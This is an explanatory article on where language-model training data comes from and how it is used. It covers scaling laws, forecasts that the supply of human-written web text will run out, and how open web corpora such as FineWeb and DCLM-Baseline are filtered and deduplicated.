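# Paid training data, open datasets and the AI data bottleneck

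## How language models use data at each stage of training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. Their developers have taken most of that text from the public web, which is large but finite. AI companies therefore also pay experts to write answers and practice tasks, license books and archives, and train models on text generated by other models. Universities, nonprofits and some companies publish open datasets, which anyone can download and inspect. Researchers use the term "data bottleneck" when a lack of suitable data limits a model's improvement more than a lack of computing power does. How much a new source of data can ease this bottleneck depends on how training uses data, which changes from one stage to the next.

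### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article is roughly 1,000 tokens. A large collection of text prepared for training is called a corpus, and developers measure its size in billions or trillions of tokens.

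A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Given some text, the model uses these numbers to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures the model's prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one in ten, and zero if it was one. Averaging the loss over a large body of text gives a single score for the model, where lower is better.

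Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers estimate it with the formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). Predicting one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, and calculating how each parameter should change takes about 4N more. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

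### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. At each position in a text, such as a web page on mending a bicycle tyre, the model predicts the next token. The text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything, and a page of 1,000 tokens provides nearly 1,000 predictions to learn from. Knowing grammar helps with these predictions, and so does knowing what a tyre lever is, so a model trained only to predict text learns a great deal about the world.

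The scale of pretraining is easiest to see in models whose makers publish everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six such models. The largest has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them to process each token. Its pretraining used sequences of about 8,000 tokens and updated the parameters after every 34 million tokens or so. After 450,000 updates, the model had processed 15.1 trillion tokens.

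In mid-training, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the data changes. A typical example is now a mathematics problem followed by the steps that lead to its answer. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term "mid-training" to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. In practice, developers use the stage to concentrate on mathematics, code and reasoning, and to train the model on much longer documents. K2-Horizon's largest model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, while the length of text it could handle at once rose to 512,000 tokens.

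Developers use a separate mid-training stage partly because the web lacks some of the data they want. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining corpora contain almost no records of an AI agent opening files, running commands and reading the results. Developers of leading coding models add hundreds of billions of tokens of such material in mid-training. Mid-training also affects what later training can achieve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result from *OctoThinker* in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose mid-training had included plenty of reasoning data, but failed on Meta's Llama models, whose mid-training had not.

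Post-training makes a text predictor useful, and its examples take several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. The model again predicts tokens, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains. The model therefore learns to write answers rather than requests.

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing one, but it provides less information. For example, someone asks for an explanation of compound interest fit for a ten-year-old, the model produces two, and a person marks the better one. Developers can use many of these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers that score well. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model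 directly from the judged pairs. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains both methods plainly.

Models also learn from scored attempts at tasks, through reinforcement learning (RL). The model receives a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, works on it in a software setting called an RL environment, and gets a score from an automatic grader, which in this case could run the program's tests. RL then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely and those behind low-scoring ones less likely. The developer supplies the task and the grader, while the model generates the attempts. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained this way with search engines, isolated computers and simulated users.

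The amount of data used at each stage varies widely between developers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training and another 50 to 100 billion from long documents. The larger model took about 47 days to train through these stages and about nine more for post-training. For supervised fine-tuning, *Who Put the I in AI?* gives 0.6 billion tokens as an example, while K2-Horizon's largest model used 330 billion. Token counts are a poor measure of the data used in reinforcement learning, because a model can attempt the same task any number of times. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports 4.4 million examples for fine-tuning and only about 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A small purchase of data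 can therefore matter in post-training, but it would be a negligible share of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

### Why more compute calls for more data

With a fixed amount of compute, a model twice as large can be trained on only half as many tokens, since C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Advice around 2020 favoured larger models over more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

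Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses to a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of training removes. A/N^α is the penalty for too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for too few training tokens. These penalties shrink more and more slowly as N and D grow. To test the result, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher's training. The formula is usually called the Chinchilla scaling law, after this model. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects,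 compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants. They recovered 240 data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and fitted the curve again. The original fit had stopped too early, and rounding made the printed constants less accurate. That fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself was trained on 20. The new fit (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) gives about 20, the figure that became a rule of thumb.

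A compute budget is best split where one percent more parameters would lower the loss as much as one percent more tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, because α and β are nearly equal, this split keeps the ratio of parameters (N) to tokens (D) almost constant as compute grows. Both then grow with roughly the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

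For a model with 10 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that the best amount of training data is about 205 billion tokens. Training on that much data takes about 6 × 10 billion × 205 billion, or 1.23 × 10^22, operations. With the Epoch AI constants, the predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.152 = 2.129, which means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 12 percent.

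| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 2.129 |
| Tenfold, all on size | 100 billion | 205 billion | 1.23 × 10^23 | 2.041 |
| Tenfold, all on data | 10 billion | 2.05 trillion | 1.23 × 10^23 | 2.043 |
| Tenfold, shared equally | 32 billion | 649 billion | 1.23 × 10^23 | 2.024 |

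The differences look small because most of each loss is the floor of 1.817. A fixed supply of data limits how much a larger model can reduce the loss. With 205 billion tokens, the data penalty is 0.152 at any model size, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.969. The formula predicts almost the same loss, 1.974, for Chinchilla, which has just 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

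This limit is a little too strict because developers can repeat text, whereas the formula assumes that every token is new, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year and web text by about 3 percent. By the square-root rule, fourfold compute calls for twice the data, so the data needed would double each year.

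### Overtraining

The 10-billion-parameter model in the table is trained on 2.05 trillion tokens, ten times the amount the Chinchilla law gives for a model of its size. Researchers call this overtraining. The model keeps improving with the extra data, but a larger model trained with the same compute would have reached a lower loss.

Developers overtrain because running a model also takes compute, about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes. By the formula, a model with the balanced ratio would need about 25 billion parameters and 510 billion tokens to match the overtrained model's loss of 2.043. Training it would take nearly 40 percent less compute, but running it would take two and a half times as much per token. After about 1.6 trillion tokens of use, total compute, including training, would be lower for the overtrained model, though it would have needed four times as much training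 data.

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) analysed this trade-off in general and concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. They trained 47 models and found that quality kept rising up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but that scaling laws fitted at ordinary ratios overstate the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes. The formula therefore makes very heavy overtraining look better than it is. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) considered the case where a model makes many attempts at a question and needs only one to succeed. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute, which favours even smaller models trained for even longer, though all the models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

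Developers now train models on far more data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter calls for. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 1,040 training tokens per parameter among models with 1 to 10 billion parameters that use every parameter on every token. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter. That is over fifteen times as many tokens as were used to train Chinchilla, which is ten times larger. Smaller models therefore add to the demand for data too.

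### Where the data comes from

Training data has four main origins. The first is the public web, such as news sites, forums, encyclopaedias, shared code and scientific papers that anyone can download. The second is existing private material, which people wrote for some other purpose and a web crawler cannot simply collect, such as printed books, a publisher's archive or a company's internal records. The third is commissioned data, which an AI company paid to have made, such as a physicist's worked answer to a set question or a practice task with its grader. The fourth is model-written text, or synthetic data, which includes human-written pages that a model has rewritten and text that a model composed from an instruction alone.

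A single training example can combine data from different origins. For instance, it may pair a commissioned programming task, written by a paid engineer, with a model's attempt at it. The stage of training doesn't determine the data's origin either. The K2 Team produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, a stage usually associated with web text.

Anyone can download and inspect an open dataset, regardless of where the data came from or the legal status of the works in it. Olmo 3's pretraining data, mostly crawled web pages and academic PDFs, is open, and so are K2-Horizon's trillions of model-written tokens. A company can also publish answers it paid experts to write, or keep its filtered copy of the public web private.

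## How much human text exists and what running out would mean

The case for a data bottleneck rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. The stock of human-written text is finite and grows slowly.
2. The amount of text that developers use to train leading models grows faster than the stock.
3. Nothing else can take the place of new human text.
4. Training sets will therefore stop growing, and models will improve more slowly as developers add compute.

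The stock of human text runs out when a single training run already includes all the suitable text, so the next run cannot have a larger supply. Training does not use text up, so a developer can train every new model on the same web page.

### Counting the text on the web

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, heavily revised in 2024). Nobody has a list of all web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index. They chose 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, then looked up how many results Google reports for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The median of the 100 estimates was also about 250 billion, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

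The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combined with the number of pages, these figures give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that varied each figure within its margin of error gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of this text is too low in quality to help a model. In one of the experiments the team relied on, a model did best when trained on only a tenth of the raw web text. The team concluded that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

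The next adjustment raises the total, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it several times. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could multiply a dataset's effective size by at most 3 to 15. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take too many passes through the data to be practical.

Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one four times gives about 400 trillion, which matches the paper's figure for the point of full use. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate allows for repetition, so if each good page counts three to five times, it represents only 60 to 100 trillion tokens of different text.

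Data from a recent model offers a check on the quality adjustment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a collection of 245 billion raw web pages, of which 97 billion remained after Reflection removed exact copies. Excluding pages in other languages, which Reflection processed separately, these contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies left 53 trillion, and filtering for quality left 9.7 trillion. The quality filter therefore kept 18 percent of the deduplicated text, well inside the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. But Reflection kept only 9 percent of the 111 trillion tokens, so the estimate may be too high if the rest of the web has as many near-copies.

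New text adds little to the stock each year. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, possibly because old pages disappear as new ones arrive, or because Google limits what it lists. Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of between 0 and 10 percent a year. The first premise is therefore sound for public text, although the stock's size is uncertain by a factor of ten.

### What crawlers may collect

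Some existing text is off limits to crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. A website can name unwelcome crawlers in a file called robots.txt, or forbid the use of its pages for AI training in its terms of service. Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024 on an audit by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues, who examined the best and most heavily used web sources in three cleaned datasets. Sites restricted crawlers' access to less than 3 percent of the tokens in 2023, but to between 20 and 33 percent in 2024.

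These figures cover the sources that developers value most, so they do not show that a third of the web has closed. For the same reason, the loss matters more than the number of tokens suggests. Companies still have the copies they collected before a new restriction, so it mainly keeps out newcomers and stops everyone from collecting what these sites publish later. Longpre expects academics to suffer most if access comes to depend on payment.

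OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* reports that many sites now block all automated visitors, which also shuts out archivists and researchers. Some publishers go further and try to damage the models that use their work.

### "Peak data" and private data

In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the world had reached "peak data". The phrase recalls "peak oil", the point at which oil production starts to fall, but people are still adding to the stock of text. It makes more sense as a claim that developers have already collected most of what the public web can offer and that there is no other source like it.

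OpenMined, a nonprofit that promotes access to private data, replies that AI has so far used less than 0.01 percent of all data. By its estimate, people, companies and governments hold the other 180 zettabytes, and the total doubles every two years. (A zettabyte is a billion terabytes.)

But that is a count of all data, and language models need text. The largest estimate in Villalobos and colleagues, which covers the open web and the parts search engines cannot index, is 3,100 trillion tokens. At four bytes each, that is about 12 petabytes, less than a ten-millionth of 180 zettabytes. The 0.01 percent figure is therefore almost useless for estimating how much unused text there is.

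Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and that messaging apps hold about the same amount. They calculate that using all of it would postpone the bottleneck by only a year and a half. They also doubt that anyone could use it all, because the text belongs to competing companies, its quality is low, and using it would seriously violate people's privacy.

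OpenMined accepts that no other public corpus is as rich as the web. Its better argument is that private data has content the web lacks. A medical model, for example, needs health records that hospitals and insurers hold and web crawlers can't reach. Such records could be valuable even if they added little to the total amount of data.

### Forecasting when demand meets the stock

For the second premise, Villalobos and colleagues collected the training-set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that they had grown about 2.4-fold a year, far faster than the stock of text. The largest sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. Nature quotes a calculation by Meta's Yann LeCun that a person would take 170,000 years to read that much. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the largest sets would go from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

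A second projection starts from compute. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the balanced ratio from the Chinchilla scaling law, the formula C = 6ND becomes

D = √(20C/6)

where D is the number of training tokens and C is training compute. A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 408 trillion tokens, and the team expected a run of that size in 2028. This projection slows down after about 2030, because chips, electricity and money limit how fast compute can grow. Giving both projections equal weight, the team arrived at a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

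Because demand grows exponentially in this model, the size of the stock has little effect on when the text runs out. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, having ten times as much text would delay that date by less than three years. Losing a third of the stock to crawler restrictions would bring it forward by about six months.

Overtraining has a larger effect than such a loss. For a given amount of compute, a model with five times the balanced number of tokens per parameter needs √5, or about 2.2, times as much data, and one with a hundred times the balanced number needs ten times as much. Villalobos and colleagues found that the full stock of text would be in use by 2027 if models were overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if they were overtrained by a factor of 100.

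The 2022 version of the forecast put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could make better training data than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Evidence that models can benefit from repeated text raised it by a further factor of two to five. The expected date became four years later because researchers changed their views on which text was usable and how often it could be reused, while the web itself had hardly changed. Further research could change the date again.

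### Training sets disclosed by late 2026

At 2.4-fold growth a year, training sets would have gone from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 58 trillion in 2026. The ones developers have disclosed are much smaller.

Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, fits more text into each token than usual. Other common tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens, so small differences between the totals below mean little.

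| Model | Year | Training tokens | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 2024 | 12 trillion | |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 5.9 trillion | Pretraining only |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 2026 | 15.1 trillion | Pretraining only |
| K2-Horizon, 7 billion parameters | 2026 | about 22 trillion | |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | Over 15 trillion with other tokenizers |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.8 trillion | 13.7 trillion different tokens, some repeated |

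From Llama 3 to Beam, the largest dataset in the table grew by about 20 percent a year, faster than the stock of human text but far slower than forecast.

The companies with the most compute do not publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders have to infer it from compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Many leading models need less. According to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took under 10^26 operations to train.

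At the balanced ratio, training with 10^26 operations takes about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the estimated stock. But Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained. At 100 times, the same compute would take about 180 trillion tokens, or 60 percent of the stock. Nobody outside the companies that train these models can tell which figure is closer without knowing the models' sizes.

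Growth in compute can also slow for reasons unrelated to data. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery that training models to reason brought similar gains for far less money. Such a pause postpones the date when demand meets the stock. The second premise describes the years up to 2024 well, but the forecast date depends on the pace since then, which is uncertain.

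### Shortages of volume, of particular text and of tasks

The bottleneck argument is about the total volume of text. Developers also complain of a lack of data when they have plenty of text but too little of one kind, or when they lack suitable tasks for reinforcement learning.

Beam's training data shows that a developer can have too much of one kind of text and too little of another. On average, Reflection used its code 2.3 times and its science and technology text 2.1 times, but its multilingual web text only 0.7 times, leaving some of it unused. The report gives two reasons for repeating datasets: to expose the model again to especially valuable text, and to "pad its token horizon", meaning to reach the planned length of training. Mathematics was scarcer still, with web pages on the subject supplying only 0.3 trillion of the 9.7 trillion tokens that survived filtering.

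Some languages have almost no text online. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) presents an open corpus for South African languages and a small model trained on it. The training set contains 2.5 billion tokens of Afrikaans, 320 million of isiZulu and only 819,000 of isiNdebele, roughly the length of a few novels. The model has 125 million parameters, so by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter it needs 2.5 billion tokens. Among these languages, only Afrikaans has that much. Crawling more English pages would not help speakers of isiNdebele.

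Reinforcement learning needs tasks at the right level of difficulty and a reliable way to score them, and ordinary web pages rarely provide either. Over four weeks, Beam generated more than 100 million attempts at such tasks, and its results were still improving at the end.

A company that pays programmers to write practice tasks may already have all the web text it wants. Its spending is evidence of a shortage of tasks, but we can't infer much from it about whether the forecast for total text volume is right.

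### If training sets stopped growing

If the supply of text were fixed, developers could still improve their models, for example by continuing to add parameters, the opposite of overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate the gains from doing this with 300 trillion tokens. They estimated that the gains would eventually level off at about what a hundredfold increase in compute would achieve if parameters and data grew together.

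The same formula suggests that models would have gained most of the benefit of more data by then. With the constants from the previous section, the penalty for too few training tokens falls from 0.152 at 205 billion tokens to about 0.011 at 300 trillion. This is a long extrapolation, since the original experiments stopped at 500 billion tokens. Small differences in loss can also correspond to noticeable differences in ability.

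Pretraining did not slow down in 2026, the first year of the forecast interval. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. In December Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which also falls, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

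Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, so the improvement came before that stage. It could have come from more text, better text, synthetic data or better methods. OpenAI's results also come from code, where models may have improved faster than on other kinds of writing. The results are evidence against the idea that pretraining has already stopped improving models, but they cannot show how much unused human text is left.

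The third premise is that nothing else can replace new human text. Paying people to write is not a realistic substitute at the scale of pretraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They estimate that the web's images are worth about 300 trillion tokens and its video about 1,350 trillion, which they judge too little to prevent a bottleneck.

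They have more hope for synthetic data and for methods that learn more from the same text, and expect such efforts to overcome the shortage. Patel and Han leave the question open. They write that if synthetic data adds little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

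## What makes a web corpus good and how open ones are built

Developers can improve a model by choosing more carefully from the text they already have. Most large open datasets of web pages start from the same free archive, Common Crawl, yet models trained on them differ widely in ability because each team processed the raw pages differently.

### Measuring quality by training models

Researchers define the quality of training data by its effect on a model. They train two models that are identical except for their data, give both the same tests, and judge the corpus that produced the higher score to be better. They use this method because nobody can judge a trillion tokens by reading samples, and people's opinions of individual pages are a poor guide to what helps a model.

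Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built its FineWeb corpus this way. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues report in *The FineWeb Datasets* that they tested each change to the corpus by training models with 1.71 billion parameters, often on just 28 billion tokens. Chance affects the scores, so they trained two models on different random samples of each version and averaged the results. The project took more than 70 models and about 80,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips.

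This method assumes that small models can show which data will suit larger ones. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with ten datasets. Scores from models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.89 with scores from models with 6.9 billion, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This supports using small models to choose data within that size range, but leading models are far larger.

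The ranking also depends on the tests. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and varied only the web text, which made up 73 percent of the training data. The corpora they compared included FineWeb-Edu, the pages from FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational; a larger version of FineWeb-Edu with a lower cut-off; and Li and colleagues' DCLM-Baseline.

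| Corpus | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 53.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu, lower cut-off | 42.4 | 44.7 | 75.4 | 53.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 53.4 | 47.0 | 76.3 | 57.0 |

Models trained on the two versions of FineWeb-Edu have the same average benchmark score, but the strict version gives better results on science questions and the looser one on everyday situations. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline score more than ten points higher on MMLU than those trained on the strict version, but lower on ARC-Challenge.

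A team that relied only on test scores could damage its corpus. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), which describes a corpus made from PDF files, reports that models scored best when the team deleted every table. Only two of the tests required understanding tables, so the team distrusted the tests and chose the second-best option, which was to clean up the broken tables and keep the rest.

### From a web page to training text

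A hypothetical beekeeping club has a web page explaining how honeybees survive the winter. The article has 600 words in 40 lines. A menu with 90 short links, a cookie notice and some advertisements surround it.

First, Common Crawl has to find the page. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), its archive holds over 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. The archive has no pages that require a login, so much of social media is missing. For each page, Common Crawl saves the HTML, the code a browser uses to display it.

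The next step is to extract the article from the HTML. Common Crawl offers ready-made plain text, but it often includes menus and other clutter. Li and colleagues compared this text with the output of two specialised extraction programs, on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 100 (perfect answers). The ready-made text scored 20.7, and the output of both programs scored more than 24. If the extraction works, the club's page now contains only the 40 lines about bees.

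Language identification comes next. A small classifier estimates the probability that the page is in English, and FineWeb keeps pages that score at least 0.65. The beekeeping article passes easily, but most web text fails. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that an English filter kept only 28 percent of the tokens in a sample of Common Crawl.

Simple rules then remove pages that look like spam, lists or broken text. FineWeb's own rules discard a page if any of these is true:

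- At most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation.
- At least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines.
- At least 67 percent of its lines have fewer than 30 characters.

The bee article passes all three rules. If the extraction program had left in the 90 menu links, 69 percent of the page's lines (90 of 130) would have been short, and the last rule would have discarded the page. Penedo and colleagues found these rules by comparing more than 50 statistics between a better and a worse set of pages, then training models to test the 16 most promising cut-offs. Together, the three rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

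Rules can also discard good text. One of FineWeb's rules removes any page containing a curly bracket. It came from C4, a corpus that Google researchers released in 2019. Hugging Face later acknowledged that the rule removed many pages with code, since many programming languages use curly brackets.

Deduplication removes repeated pages. If a gardening site copies the club's article and rewrites the introduction, a search for identical pages will miss the copy, and comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long. MinHash solves both problems by giving each page a short fingerprint.

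FineWeb's version of MinHash splits a page into all its overlapping five-word sequences, of which the bee article has 596. A hash function turns each sequence into a seemingly random number, and the program records only the smallest. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two combined. Each of these different sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two pages' smallest numbers match with probability s.

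The program repeats this with 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program catches about 5 percent of pairs of pages with a similarity of 0.5, 77 percent at 0.75 and over 99.9 percent at 0.9. If the gardening site's copy shares 540 of the article's 596 sequences and has 56 of its own, their similarity s is 540/652, or 0.83, and the program catches the copy 97 percent of the time. When it does, it keeps one of the two pages at random.

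Common Crawl revisits many pages, so a team must also decide whether to remove duplicates within each snapshot of the web or across all of them. Penedo and colleagues got better models by removing duplicates within each snapshot, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion. Removing them across all 96 snapshots left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models, although the researchers had expected it to work better. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived this process was worse than the nine tenths removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They think that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with only a few copies can do harm.

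Finally, a classifier scores the page. For FineWeb-Edu, the team had Meta's Llama 3 model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Running Llama 3 on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they used most of these ratings to train a much smaller model to predict them. The small model rated the whole corpus in 6,000 hours of chip time, and FineWeb-Edu kept the pages that scored at least 3. A clear explanation of how bees keep warm might score 3 or 4, and the club's price list for honey perhaps 1.

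### What the main open corpora added

FineWeb made a very large, documented corpus available to anyone. Its first release in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and it has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens from web pages that a classifier rated as educational. Penedo and colleagues trained models on 350 billion tokens from each corpus they compared. Filtering with the classifier raised the score on MMLU from 33 to 37 percent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best open corpus needed about 300 billion.

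DCLM-Baseline came out of a public contest in 2024. Li and colleagues released 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text from Common Crawl, along with a fixed training recipe and 53 tests, so that teams could compete on data alone. The researchers also compared seven ways to select pages. The best was one of the simplest, a program called fastText that classifies a page by its words and word pairs. Selecting pages that many other sites link to gave worse results than not selecting at all.

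The examples used to train the classifier made a large difference. When Li and colleagues gave fastText Wikipedia articles as examples of good text, a language model trained on the pages it selected scored 35.7 on their main scale. The score rose to 41.0 when they instead used answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. They kept the top tenth of pages, which left 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of this text plus some mathematics and code, scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much training compute.

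Earlier corpora often added books, Wikipedia and scientific papers to compensate for weak web text. Li and colleagues found that adding a mixture of such sources still helped C4 but lowered their own corpus's score from 31.1 to 29.5, because the mixture was worse than the web pages it replaced.

FinePDFs added PDFs, which earlier projects had ignored. They make up only about 0.6 percent of Common Crawl, but many are reports, manuals and government papers that took a lot of work to write. Common Crawl used to cut off any file after one megabyte, so about a quarter of the PDFs were incomplete. The team tried to download 303 million files again but recovered only 137 million usable ones, because many of the old links no longer worked.

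Extracting the text was also harder than for web pages, because a PDF records where to draw each character but may not record which paragraph it belongs to. The team used software that needs little computing power for most files, and an AI model that reads images of pages for scanned documents. On blank or purely decorative pages, that model sometimes generated whole paragraphs that weren't there, which the team had to find and delete.

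FinePDFs has more than 3 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. The longest 5 percent of its documents exceed 68,000 characters, compared with 11,000 to 13,000 in the web corpora, which makes it useful for teaching models to handle long texts. In Hugging Face's tests, a mixture of FinePDFs, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline did better than version 2 of Nemotron-CC, an open corpus from the chip maker NVIDIA. These tests used small models trained on only 36 billion tokens and compared ranks, so they don't show how large the advantage is or whether it would last in a long training run.

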